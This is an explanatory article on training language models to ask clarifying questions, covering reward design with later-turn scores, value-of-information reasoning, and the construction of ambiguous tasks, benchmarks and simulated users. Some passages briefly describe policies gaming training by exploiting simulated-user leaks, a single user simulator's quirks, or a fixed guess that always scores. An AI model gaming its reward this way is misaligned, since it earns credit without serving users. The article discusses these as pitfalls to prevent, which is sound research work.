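# Training Language Models to Ask Before Acting with Rewards from Later Conversation Turns

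## Why a question earns little when each reply is scored alone

A clarifying question is one that a language model asks its user, before it answers or acts, about what the user wants. Chat assistants need such questions because people leave things out of their requests. Agents, which are models that can also run code, search the web or buy things, need them more because a wrong purchase does more harm than a wrong sentence. Researchers have tried several ways of training models to ask, and most of them score a question by the result it leads to some turns later.

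Suppose a user tells a travel agent program, "Book me a flight to Portland on Friday." The request is ambiguous, meaning that it leaves out something that changes the right result, because there is a Portland in Oregon and another in Maine. The user's full intention, including which city they mean, is the hidden goal. The model can buy a ticket to Oregon, which is the more likely guess, or it can ask "Oregon or Maine?" The ticket looks like finished work, while the question takes a little of the user's time and gives them nothing yet.

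### How training turns scores into behaviour

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be useful, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model being trained is called the policy, because it assigns probabilities to the possible next replies in a conversation. The policy writes replies to a set of prompts, a second model gives each reply a numerical score called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. A rollout is one sampled run, which can be a single reply or a whole simulated conversation.

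Each adjustment depends on the reply's advantage, which is its score minus the policy's average score in the same situation. Training makes a reply more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Two common algorithms differ mainly in how they get the average. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an extra network to predict it, and also limits how much one round of updates can change a reply's probability. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) doesn't use an extra network. It samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

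A third method, DPO (direct preference optimization), uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked better, instead of a numerical reward. For each reply, let *m* be the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Training minimises −log σ(β(*m*_better − *m*_worse)), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the frozen copy. This raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one.

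These algorithms do not require the score to cover any particular amount of the conversation. In ordinary RLHF it covers very little. Lambert notes that many implementations treat the entire reply as a single action, so the episode ends before the user responds. A score that ignores everything after the reply is called an immediate reward.

### Two replies, two ways of scoring

In an invented example, 70% of the people who send the Portland request want Oregon. The right ticket is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one 0, and having to read and answer a question subtracts 0.05. The immediate reward depends only on whether the reply itself contains the right booking.

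| Reply | Immediate reward, on average | Final result if the user wants Oregon | Final result if the user wants Maine | Final result, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book Oregon | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Ask, then book | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Suppose GRPO samples a group of four attempts, three of which book Oregon while one asks. Under the immediate reward, if the hidden goal is Oregon, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75, and the question gets an advantage of −0.75. If the hidden goal is Maine, all four attempts score 0 and the policy learns nothing. Each group therefore makes asking less likely or leaves it unchanged, and after enough training the policy stops asking.

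Scoring by the final result gives the question a positive advantage on average. In the Oregon group, the question scores just below the group average, with an advantage of −0.04. In the Maine group, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 0.95, so the question's advantage is about +0.71. Weighted 70 to 30, the average advantage is about +0.19. All of the gain comes from conversations in which the guess would have failed, so the training tasks have to include a reasonable number of them. However, the usual form of GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of scores within its group, which makes the tiny loss in the Oregon group exactly as large as the big gain in the Maine group. Since Oregon groups are more common, training would again favor guessing. A reward that counts later turns is necessary here, but this division can cancel its benefit.

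Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison in *CollabLLM*, using a programming request. The user wanted a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library. One reply supplied code immediately, assuming that the user wanted everything in lower case and common words removed. The other asked which tokenizer to use and how to handle errors. A language model judging helpfulness favoured the code. A measure of task success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the reply with the question did not yet provide an answer. Adding terms for efficiency and engagement gave the question a slight advantage, but it scored clearly higher only under what Wu and colleagues call a multiturn-aware reward, which averages the results of simulated continuations. This is a single example, chosen to show the rewards working as intended.

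Human annotators seem to lean the same way as the helpfulness judge. They usually rank candidates for the next reply without seeing what would follow. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that this leads annotators to prefer complete but presumptuous answers. They propose double-turn preferences, in which the annotator answers the clarifying question and sees the next reply before judging. UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference pairs, provides some support for their explanation, although its labels are synthetic. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) found questions of any sort in 13.77% of the dataset's preferred replies and 18.35% of its rejected ones.

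People judge clarifying questions more favorably when they go through the exchange themselves. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 participants make everyday decisions with an assistant, and half of them first answered two clarifying questions. That half reported higher satisfaction and felt that the answers fitted them better, unsurprisingly, since the assistant had tailored its answers to their replies. They also spent less time checking the answers and more often accepted them unchanged, including answers with a planted mistake. Satisfaction at the end of a conversation is therefore a poor measure of whether the user got the right result.

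### A decision problem with a hidden goal

The Portland request is a small example of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which an agent acts step by step without seeing the full state. *IntentRL* (2026), a method for training models to question users before a long research task, treats the user's complete intention as the state, which is hidden from the model and fixed for the whole dialogue. The model observes only the conversation so far and acts by asking a clarifying question. The user's response is then added to the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the goal can instead change between turns, as when the traveller decides on Saturday after all, and the benchmark scores only the last turn.

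*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats asking questions and taking actions as one problem, with a reward in two parts. The first part is a goal reward, which depends on the hidden goal and arrives only when the conversation ends. The second is a penalty, subtracted from the first, for the burden on the user along the way: reading a question, typing an answer, or putting up with a wrong action.

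In this setting a question does nothing to the outside world. Asking "Oregon or Maine?" reserves no seat. What changes is the model's belief about the goal, so the question is worth exactly as much as the improvement in the decision that follows. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a rule:

- The value of acting now is the expected utility of the best available action under the current belief. For Portland, that is 0.7.
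- The value after asking is the same quantity worked out for each possible answer and averaged by how likely each answer is. Either answer settles the city, so it is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.
- The value of information is the difference, 0.3. The model should ask if this exceeds the cost of the question, here 0.05.

With these numbers, asking raises the expected reward as long as the model is less than 95% sure of Oregon. That threshold rises with the reward for a correct answer, so a model told to ask whenever its confidence drops below a fixed figure will ask too often in some tasks or too rarely in others. Dong and colleagues, for example, made a correct medical diagnosis worth ten times a correct guess in an animal guessing game. If the right ticket were worth 10 and asking still subtracted 0.05, the model should keep asking until it is 99.5% sure.

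Under this rule, asking can also be the worse choice. Suppose the airline lets the user switch a wrong booking, and the total bother of switching subtracts 0.1 from its value. Booking Oregon at once is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, slightly more than the 0.95 from asking first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found in their experiments that when users could easily correct an answer, a question often added nothing. They also point out that earlier training methods generally end the conversation as soon as the model commits to an answer. Stopping there leaves out the user's chance to correct the model, which probably makes questions look better than they are.

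Both methods run while the model is in use and require no training, which makes them a useful baseline. On a household planning task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method satisfied 56–59% of user preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to clarify, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Training needs to improve on results like these to be worth the extra effort.

### Asking too little and asking too much

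Without special training, language models have usually erred by asking too little. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The models typically answered over 95% of the time, and even those most inclined to ask did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Yet when told to label questions as ambiguous or not, most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. This slightly overstates their ability, since many also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. The models were old by 2026 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5 among them), so the exact rates may no longer hold. But more computation when answering does not obviously help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that general-purpose reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as reasoning effort rose.

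Simply telling a model to ask more questions tends to make it ask too many. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) reports that a prompted model overused clarifying questions on the same kind of trivia. In a user study by Wu and colleagues, one participant complained that an assistant prompted to be proactive "asked me the same questions over and over." Training can also make a model ask unnecessary questions about clear requests or things the user has already said.

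A fair test has to penalise both wrong assumptions and repeated or irrelevant questions, as *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) does. A flat penalty on irrelevant questions would push models back towards guessing, so the benchmark divides that penalty by a constant between 2 and 3, raised to the power of the number of relevant preferences the user has yet to reveal. If the constant is 2, the penalty for an irrelevant question is one eighth of a point when three preferences are still unknown and a full point when all are known.

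### The order of the work

Training on later results requires tasks that pair an incomplete request with a record of the user's hidden goal. The set also needs clear requests, or the policy will learn to ask questions even when it doesn't need to. A simulated user, usually another language model with the hidden goal in its instructions, answers the policy's questions. Human volunteers would be too slow and expensive for the number of conversations involved.

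Developers have to define the reward by deciding what counts as a good result, how many turns ahead to look, and how much to subtract for taking up the user's time. They can then train the model with DPO, PPO or GRPO. When training covers several turns, they also have to work out which turns deserve credit for the result, a problem called credit assignment. If the traveller ends up in Maine as intended, the question about the city deserves some credit, but a second question about seat colour probably deserves none.

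A policy may score well in training because it has learned the quirks of one simulated user rather than when to ask. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues train it with one user simulator and test it with another.

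## Making tasks that leave something out

The hard part of making a training task is choosing which detail of the hidden goal to leave out of the request. If that detail doesn't change the right result, or if the policy can look it up, asking about it only wastes the user's time.

### Where the hidden goal comes from

The most common approach is to start with a complete task and remove something. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, did this with 500 bug reports from open-source software. They used GPT-5 to label the kinds of information in each report, such as error messages or steps for reproducing the bug, and then to write three versions that each left some kinds out. They checked 50 of the 1,500 rewrites by hand. On a sample of 700, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7% with the rewrites. The original report serves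 as the hidden goal and the project's own tests are used for scoring, so nobody has to write a new goal or new tests. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, treat exam-style questions similarly and keep a checklist of the details they removed or blurred.

The simulated user knows only what the original contained, so a sensible question about something the reporter never wrote down looks like a bad one, even if a real person could have answered it.

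Developers can also collect requests that people already interpret in different ways. *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) starts from about 300 web search topics. Someone who types "Neil Young" may want albums, a biography, lyrics or tour dates, and any one of these can serve as the hidden goal. Annotators turned the keywords into conversational requests and rated each from 1 (little or no clarification needed) to 4 (highly ambiguous). A request for information on "worm" got a 4, and a question about the average charitable donation got a 1. An advantage over tasks made by deleting details automatically is that the different readings come from real searches. But the labelling takes a lot of human work, and an answer about Neil Young is harder to score than a repaired program.

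The third source is finished work. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) uses long written descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into at least 20 details, each with a yes-or-no check. A program hid between 1 and 15 of them and summarised the rest as a short request for an image. One request mentions a yellow caution sign on a pole, but not the black horse and buggy painted on the sign. After asking its questions, the policy writes a full description, and its reward is the share of hidden details that the description recovers. The untrained model recovered 14.8% of the hidden details without asking anything, so most of them were hard to guess.

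This method can turn almost any document into a training task. *IntentRL* similarly makes detailed research queries vaguer, and Wu and colleagues' CollabLLM withholds finished articles and complete coding and maths problems from the user's first message. However, finished work contains many details its owner may not care about. For example, another hidden detail of the caution sign picture is that two birds are sitting apart, and the reward counts this as much as the horse and buggy. Pranav M R and colleagues found that weighting details by importance hardly changed their results, but a language model had set the weights too.

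Removing details from a complete task seems the most practical choice for agents, because such tasks often come with an automatic test of success. Researchers can also use that test to check whether the missing details mattered.

### LHAW: remove a detail, then run trials

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline around this idea in *LHAW*. The tasks are long jobs for agents: office work in a simulated software company, repairs to large programs, and errands that need several online tools. The researchers first discarded tasks that models could not do even with full instructions. They kept a repair or errand only if every reference model succeeded at least once in three attempts. The office tasks were too hard for that rule, so the researchers kept the 13 out of 33 on which models passed at least half of the intermediate checkpoints on average.

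A language model then marks the removable pieces of each prompt and sorts them into four kinds.

| Kind of information | What the agent no longer knows | Example of an incomplete request |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or when it is finished | "Write the summary." |
| Constraint | Limits, rules or methods | "Book a reasonable flight." |
| Input | Which file, source or system to use | "Use the latest dataset." |
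| Context | Background knowledge or who is involved | "Send the report to the team." |

The same model scores each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 on two measures. Criticality measures how badly a wrong value would damage the result, and guessability measures how easily the agent could recover the right one. The priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). The required name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the agent can't work out the name unless someone provides it. An equally critical input file scores 0.5 if the agent could find it by listing a folder.

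Severity depends on how many pieces the pipeline removes, usually one or two, and on how it removes them. For example, one office task requires a spreadsheet's header cells to be sky blue and gives an exact colour code. The "delete" method leaves only an instruction to change the background colour. "Vaguify" replaces the code with "a specific shade of blue", and "genericize" replaces it with "an appropriate color".

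In the last step, agents attempt each incomplete version several times. The pipeline records the final state of every attempt, meaning which checkpoints it passed, and sorts the versions by the results:

- Outcome-critical: every attempt fails.
- Divergent: some attempts succeed, but the final states differ.
- Benign: the attempts reach the same successful state, so the agent can infer what is missing.
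- New task: every attempt fails in the same way, and a language model judges that they all did what the altered prompt literally requested.

The last group covers removals that still leave a clear request. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", the agent has no reason to ask anything, but the original scorer will mark its answer wrong.

Deleting information from the 13 office tasks produced 233 candidates: 146 outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The published set has 285 versions across all three sources. Claude Opus 4.5 solved every complete version of the set's 50 outcome-critical errands, but only 14% of the incomplete ones. It solved 70% of the incomplete ones when it could ask a simulated user questions, so the missing information seems to have caused most of the failures.

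The trials also show that severity is hard to predict from the wording. On the office tasks, vague replacements produced more outcome-critical versions than deletion did, 173 against 146. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" encourages a confident wrong guess, whereas a gap is easier to notice. In *AM-Bench*, by contrast, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one complete and six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks, and found that missing information reduced success more than ambiguous wording did, whether it concerned the goal, the context or the constraints. Their ambiguous versions allow several definite readings, which differs somewhat from using a vague phrase, so the results may not conflict.

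Huang and colleagues also found that trials can produce the wrong result when the scorer looks only at the finished work. When they obscured or removed a constraint, agents finished the work almost as often as before (a drop of 2 percentage points), but the share of runs that obeyed the constraint fell by 73 points. Such a scorer would have classed most of these changes as benign.

LHAW's labels also depend on which model ran the trials. GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical repair tasks without the missing details, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them. A developer should therefore repeat the trials with the policy they intend to train. They should also run more than a few, because a model that guesses right 30% of the time will fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time.

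### QuestBench: exactly one missing value

Trials can show that a detail matters, but in a small enough problem a developer can prove it. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) uses reasoning problems that each have a set of variables, the constraints that link them, the values already known, and a target to work out. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem asks how many she has now. If she began with *x*₀ eggs, ate *x*₁ and has *y* left, then *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁ and *x*₁ = 1, but nobody can work out *y* without knowing *x*₀.

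A set of variables is sufficient if knowing their values would determine the target. In every incomplete QuestBench problem, the smallest sufficient set contains one variable, here *x*₀. The model chooses from a list of questions. Asking for *x*₀ is correct, asking for *x*₁ is redundant, and "No questions needed" is wrong. A search through the constraints finds the correct choice, so nobody has to judge whether a question sounds helpful. A problem that needs several values reduces to this case once the model has asked all but one of the necessary questions.

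Li and colleagues built the maths problems by removing one necessary value together with any irrelevant ones, so the model has to work out which of several unknowns it needs. In some of their planning problems, which involve stacking blocks, the unknowns don't affect the shortest plan, so the correct response is "No questions needed".

The best models of early 2025, now long out of date, chose correctly on more than 80% of the maths problems but less than half of the logic and planning ones. A more durable finding is that being able to solve a problem did not mean a model could tell what was missing from it. The models' logic scores hardly changed when Li and colleagues counted only problems that the model could solve in complete form.

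QuestBench is much tidier than a conversation, since few users write their constraints as equations. It also excludes requests that have several readings, each of which the model could answer. The Portland request is one of these, but it is useful in the same way as a QuestBench problem because a single clarifying answer settles it.

### IN3: vague and clear instructions

*Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset of everyday instructions instead of formal problems, called IN3 (Intention-in-Interaction). People wrote a few example tasks, and GPT-4 generated many more, in categories from cookery to programming. GPT-4 then suggested whether each task was vague, what details were missing, possible answers, and how important each missing detail was on a scale of 1 to 3. Human annotators revised these suggestions. For a request to find the best yoga class "in my city", the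 city has importance 3 because the search can't begin without it, and what the user means by "best" has importance 2.

The training set contains 1,012 vague tasks, which are missing 3.6 details on average, and 249 clear ones. Qian and colleagues used it to generate example conversations and trained a model to imitate them. The example for a clear task contains no questions, only a statement that the task is clear and a restatement of the goal.

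The importance levels are useful because a model that asked about every missing detail would exhaust its users, and only about 17% of those details are at level 3. But IN3 has no correct final results, as Zhao and colleagues note, so a developer can't run trials to find out whether a detail changes the result and has to rely on the annotators' opinions of its importance.

### Five checks on the flight request

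Suppose a developer wants to use "Book me a flight to Portland on Friday" as a training task. The complete version specifies Portland, Maine. The user's profile lists Chicago as their home city, and the scorer checks the ticket. The developer can test the task as follows.

1. The model fails without the detail. The developer runs the short request several times with Maine as the hidden goal. If the model keeps buying tickets to Oregon, the missing word matters. However, the developer shouldn't keep only the versions that fail. Every Portland request left in the set would then have Maine as its answer, and the policy could learn to book Maine without asking. LHAW's outcome-critical tasks would carry the same risk if someone trained on them alone. The set should include the same request with Oregon as the hidden goal, so that no fixed guess always works.

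2. The model succeeds with the detail. The developer adds "Maine" and runs the task again. If the model still fails, perhaps because it can't work the payment page, then the user's answer won't rescue the booking and the question will earn nothing. This can remove a lot of tasks. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, the coding agent failed on more than half of the complete reports.

3. The detail is not in the context. If the user's calendar says "Friday, dinner with Ana, Portland ME", the agent should read the calendar instead of interrupting. Tools can reveal the answer too, for example if the flight search lists only one Portland. Huang and colleagues therefore compare the complete and incomplete versions of everything the agent can see, including the names, descriptions, outputs and error messages of its tools. LHAW edits only the prompt, so its trials reveal such a leak only if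 an agent happens to find it.

4. Irrelevant details of similar wording are present. Chicago has two large airports, and the request doesn't say which one the user prefers. Suppose that on this Friday only O'Hare has flights to either Portland. "Which Chicago airport?" sounds just like "Which Portland?", but its answer can't change the ticket. Without such details, a policy can do well by asking about any place name that looks incomplete. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, found that four recent models uncovered facts that changed the best plan only slightly more often than similar facts that didn't (39–52% against 32–41%).

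5. A clear twin exists. This is "Book me a flight to Portland, Maine, on Friday", with the same tools, calendar and scorer. Any question about the city now costs the user time and gains nothing. Because the two requests differ only in the missing detail, the policy can't succeed by asking whenever it sees "Portland" or whenever a request is about flights. The developer already has the twin, since it is the complete version that the model passed earlier.

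The Portland request passes if the calendar is empty and the flight search covers both cities. A request for "a nice seat" might not pass, because if the scorer ignores seats, the model will succeed without asking and learn nothing from the missing detail.

### How many requests should be clear

These checks make each task useful, but what the policy learns also depends on the mix of ambiguous and clear requests. With the earlier numbers, a guess at an ambiguous request is right 70% of the time and a question subtracts 0.05 from the reward. If every request in the set is ambiguous, a policy that always asks averages 0.95. A policy that asks only when a request is ambiguous behaves identically on that set and gets the same reward, so training on it can't teach the model when not to ask.

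Three existing datasets mix ambiguous and clear questions in very different proportions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) lists 16% of the questions in PACIFIC as ambiguous, 22% in Abg-CoQA and 79% in AmbigNQ. PACIFIC has questions about financial tables, such as one about an amount that could be for either of two years. Abg-CoQA's questions are about short passages, and AmbigNQ's are about general knowledge. The table applies the invented costs from the flight example to each mixture.

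| Training set | Ambiguous share | Never ask | Always ask | Ask only if ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACIFIC | 16% | 0.952 | 0.950 | 0.992 |
| Abg-CoQA | 22% | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.989 |
| AmbigNQ | 79% | 0.763 | 0.950 | 0.961 |
| Only ambiguous requests | 100% | 0.700 | 0.950 | 0.950 |

On AmbigNQ's mixture, always asking is nearly as good as asking selectively, so the policy gains little by learning when to ask. On PACIFIC's mixture, selective asking has a larger advantage, but never asking is slightly better than always asking. A policy that can't yet recognise ambiguity might therefore stop asking questions before it learns to.

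A lopsided set can also make a model look better than it is. IN3's test set has 95 vague tasks and 13 clear ones. Qian and colleagues report that their trained model judged vagueness correctly 85% of the time, ahead of GPT-4 at 82%, but a program that labelled every task vague would have scored 88%. Counting a model's clarifying questions separately for clear and ambiguous requests is more informative. When Li, Wu and Meng prompted a 7-billion-parameter model to choose between asking and answering on PACIFIC, it asked for clarification more often on clear questions (about 41%) than on ambiguous ones (about 33%).

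A model trained only on requests with missing details can still ask too few questions. Every task in Pranav M R and colleagues' set hid at least one detail, but during training the policy had to ask exactly one question for each hidden detail. It learned what to ask but got no practice in deciding when to stop. When they later let it choose how many questions to ask, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details.

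The best mix of ambiguous and clear requests depends partly on where people will use the model. In the flight example, asking gains 0.25 on average if the request is ambiguous and loses 0.05 if it is clear, so a policy that can't tell which it is should ask whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one in six. A policy trained mostly on ambiguous requests will tend to overestimate that chance, and will ask too often if most of its real users make clear requests. A developer who has clear twins can set the mix to match the requests they expect.

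## Building the simulated user who answers

After creating the Portland requests with hidden goals, the developer builds a simulated user to reply when the policy asks "Oregon or Maine?" The simulated user's replies determine how much reward the policy gets for asking, so its prompt is effectively part of the reward.

### Deciding how it should behave

The simulated user needs the facts to answer any sensible question, or the policy will get a made-up answer. Ask2Decide, a benchmark by Tang and colleagues, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses. Its simulated user has a few notes with facts that the agent's records lack. Each note is one sentence about one object, such as "vehicle 1 must be back ...".

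A model given the whole goal can easily reveal too much of it. If it answers "Is there anything else I should know?" with every detail, the policy will learn to open each conversation with that question instead of working out what is missing. The simulated user in Ask2Decide therefore answers only questions about specific objects, and asks the agent to narrow down any question that covers more than three. In DiscoBench, a search benchmark that appears in The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*, the simulated user releases a prewritten clue when the agent asks a useful question. Zhang and colleagues filter out answers that leak the solution. These rules make the simulated user somewhat less realistic, since a real traveller might well answer the general question with "Yes, I mean the one in Maine."

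The simulated user should answer irrelevant questions truthfully, but without revealing the missing details. If the policy asks "Window or aisle?", the reply should be something like "I don't mind." The model playing the user may add "but make sure it's Portland, Maine", and then the irrelevant question leads to the right ticket. A reward based on the final result would reinforce that question as much as one about the city. A stricter prompt helps prevent these additions, and also helps against policies that learn to exploit them. People don't always answer relevant questions well, so *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for clarification over several turns, prompts its simulated user to give six types of response, which human annotators checked.

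After a wrong result, the simulated user can accept it, reject it without giving a reason, hint at the problem, or state the correct fact. The user's reaction affects the value of guessing, because a wrong guess has little downside if the user always explains how to fix it.

Finally, the simulated user has to leave at some point. If it answers politely forever, the model loses nothing by asking repeated questions unless the reward penalizes them. Prompted models are bad at leaving. When Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, told models to mark the end of a conversation, GPT-5.6-Sol did so in about half of its conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 22%. A turn limit is a crude solution, but a limit of five user turns would cover 91% of the conversations in WildChat, a large public collection of people's chats with AI models.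 Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked the timing more directly by asking nine annotators to put themselves in the user's place and judge whether the simulated user had left when a person would.

### A prompted assistant or a model trained on users

The easiest simulated user to build is an ordinary assistant model prompted to play a person. The alternative is to fine-tune a model on transcripts like WildChat's to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Gul and colleagues compared the two on 2,000 goals, with four conversations for each. They counted a conversation as valid if it ended properly, passed a basic quality check, included at least 80% of the goal's details and was classified as human-written by at least one of three programs that detect machine-written text.

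| Who speaks as the user | Details stated | Passed as human | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| UserLM-8B, fine-tuned on user messages | 64% | 50% | 13% |
| SFTUser-14B, fine-tuned on user messages | 61% | 41% | 14% |
| UserLM-2.0, fine-tuned and then trained with rewards | 88% | 72% | 46% |
| Real people | 96% | 100% | 80% |

Prompted models stay on topic but don't write like people. The two that Gul and colleagues examined for this stated 70–77% of the goal in their first message, compared with 56% for real users. Fine-tuned models sound more natural but drift off topic or end the conversation before they have said everything. In training, a simulated user that reveals too much of the goal at the start makes the task too easy, and one that never mentions a necessary detail, such as Maine, makes even a good policy fail.

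Fixing the opening request, as in the Portland task, prevents the first problem only until the policy asks something.

### How far simulated users are from people

The most thorough comparison of simulated users with people is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves airline and retail customers. A language model normally plays the customer, but they had 451 people play the role, and then ran 31 models in it with the same agent.

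Their User-Sim Index runs from 0 to 100 and is the plain average of six scores:

- Communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages.
- Information pattern, or how much the customer tells the agent in each turn.
- Clarification, which includes how often the customer sounds unsure or certain.
- Error reaction, which covers emotion, accusations and changes of approach.
- Outcomes, or how closely the agent's success rate matches its success rate with people.
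- Ratings, or how closely the simulated customer's answers to a survey match people's.

Each of the four behavioural scores is the average of several feature scores. If a feature has the value *M* for the simulated customer and *H* for people, its score is 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*), which is 100 when the two values are equal. For example, 29.0% of people's turns were short but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's were, which gives a score of 200 / 30, or about 7. For outcomes, the researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, average the gap in success rates across the levels (weighted by the number of tasks in each) and subtract that average from 1. For ratings, they subtract the average disagreement from 1. They multiply both results by 100.

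The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The realistic ceiling is 92.7, the score people got when Zhou and colleagues compared three separate groups of participants with one another.

The overall gap is a little misleading for training a model to ask questions. Nearly two thirds of it comes from communication style and ratings, but a policy can still learn when to ask from a customer who is too polite. The gaps in information pattern (86.6 against 97.9) and clarification (74.5 against 88.0) matter more. However, the behavioural scores depend on word lists and text patterns, so they can't measure whether a customer answered a particular question helpfully.

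Success rates are easier to interpret. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, most of whom made its work easier. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that the rate was 82–84% with three newer prompted models as customers and the same 63.6% with people. But their agent was GPT-5.5, and Zhou and colleagues got the human figure with GPT-5.2. If both 63.6% figures come from the same human conversations, the stronger agent explains part of the gap between simulated customers and people.

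Better models haven't solved the problem. On a version of the index without ratings, Phan and colleagues measured 76.7 for GPT-5.5 and 69.3 for Claude Opus 5, compared with 91.8 for people. Prompting doesn't easily fix it either. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their own findings and tested it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

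### Ask2Decide: decoy facts and withheld corrections

Tang and colleagues studied a narrower question, how people give information to an agent that plans for them. In one of their tasks, an agent plans rides for two vehicles. According to the agent's records, vehicle 1 can stay out until 11:40. The user knows that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 today and vehicle 2 by 10:40. The deadline for vehicle 2 is a decoy, which Tang and colleagues call a twin. It sounds as important as the deadline for vehicle 1, but it doesn't change which plan is best.

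A solver, a program that finds the best plan mathematically, decides which facts matter. It gives a plan a loss of 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. For each hidden fact, it computes every plan's loss if the fact is true and if it is not, and takes the worse of the two. The smallest such loss that any plan can achieve is the fact's regret:

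regret = min over plans of max(loss without the fact, loss with the fact)

A decoy has zero regret because one plan is best either way. Regret resembles the value of information in the Portland example, except that it uses the worst case instead of an average over probabilities.

A fact can lower the best possible outcome and still have no regret. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so asking about the price is useless. Regret also depends on what the agent already knows. The 10:00 deadline has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that has only the records and 0.007 for one that has learned all the other facts. A question's value can therefore change during a conversation, which makes it harder to give the question a fixed score.

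To see how people answer, the researchers had 19 participants play the user in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. The participants could see the notes and check each plan against the true conditions. Even so, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan rejected it or hinted at the problem without giving the correcting fact. A language model with a plain prompt left the fact out of only 7% of its replies. People also wrote shorter replies, averaging 24 characters to the model's 35, excluding spaces and punctuation. The setup may account for some of these differences, because the web app blocked pasting and a volunteer playing a dispatcher has less reason to explain than a real dispatcher whose driver will be late.

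Tang and colleagues then used these sessions to calibrate a simulated user, CalOp, which produces each reply in three steps:

1. Ordinary code draws the behaviour at random, at the rates it had among nine of the participants. This settles whether to accept, reject, hint or correct, how many facts to give at most, and how long the reply should be.
2. A language model picks out the notes that the agent's message literally asks about.
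3. The language model writes the reply, with real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

Having code choose the behaviour is sensible, because a language model told to "sometimes withhold the answer" cannot reliably do so 43% of the time. CalOp withheld the fact in 48% of replies to wrong plans. Across 11 measures of style and content, its replies' average distance from people's was 0.213, against 0.395 for the plain prompt. CalOp gave a wrong or invented answer 1.1% of the time. However, the comparison included replies from the nine participants whose behaviour had set the rates, so CalOp may match new people less closely.

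When CalOp played the user, four recent models' first plans were impossible to carry out on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when the models had all the facts from the start. Asking more questions didn't help much. On 17 of the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered, along with 39% of the decoys.

### What over-cooperation does to the worth of a question

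The value of 0.95 for asking in the Portland example assumes that the user always gives a clear answer. If answers identify the city only 80% of the time and the policy has to guess the other 20% of the time, asking is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.89. A simulated user that answers every question clearly therefore makes asking look better than it is.

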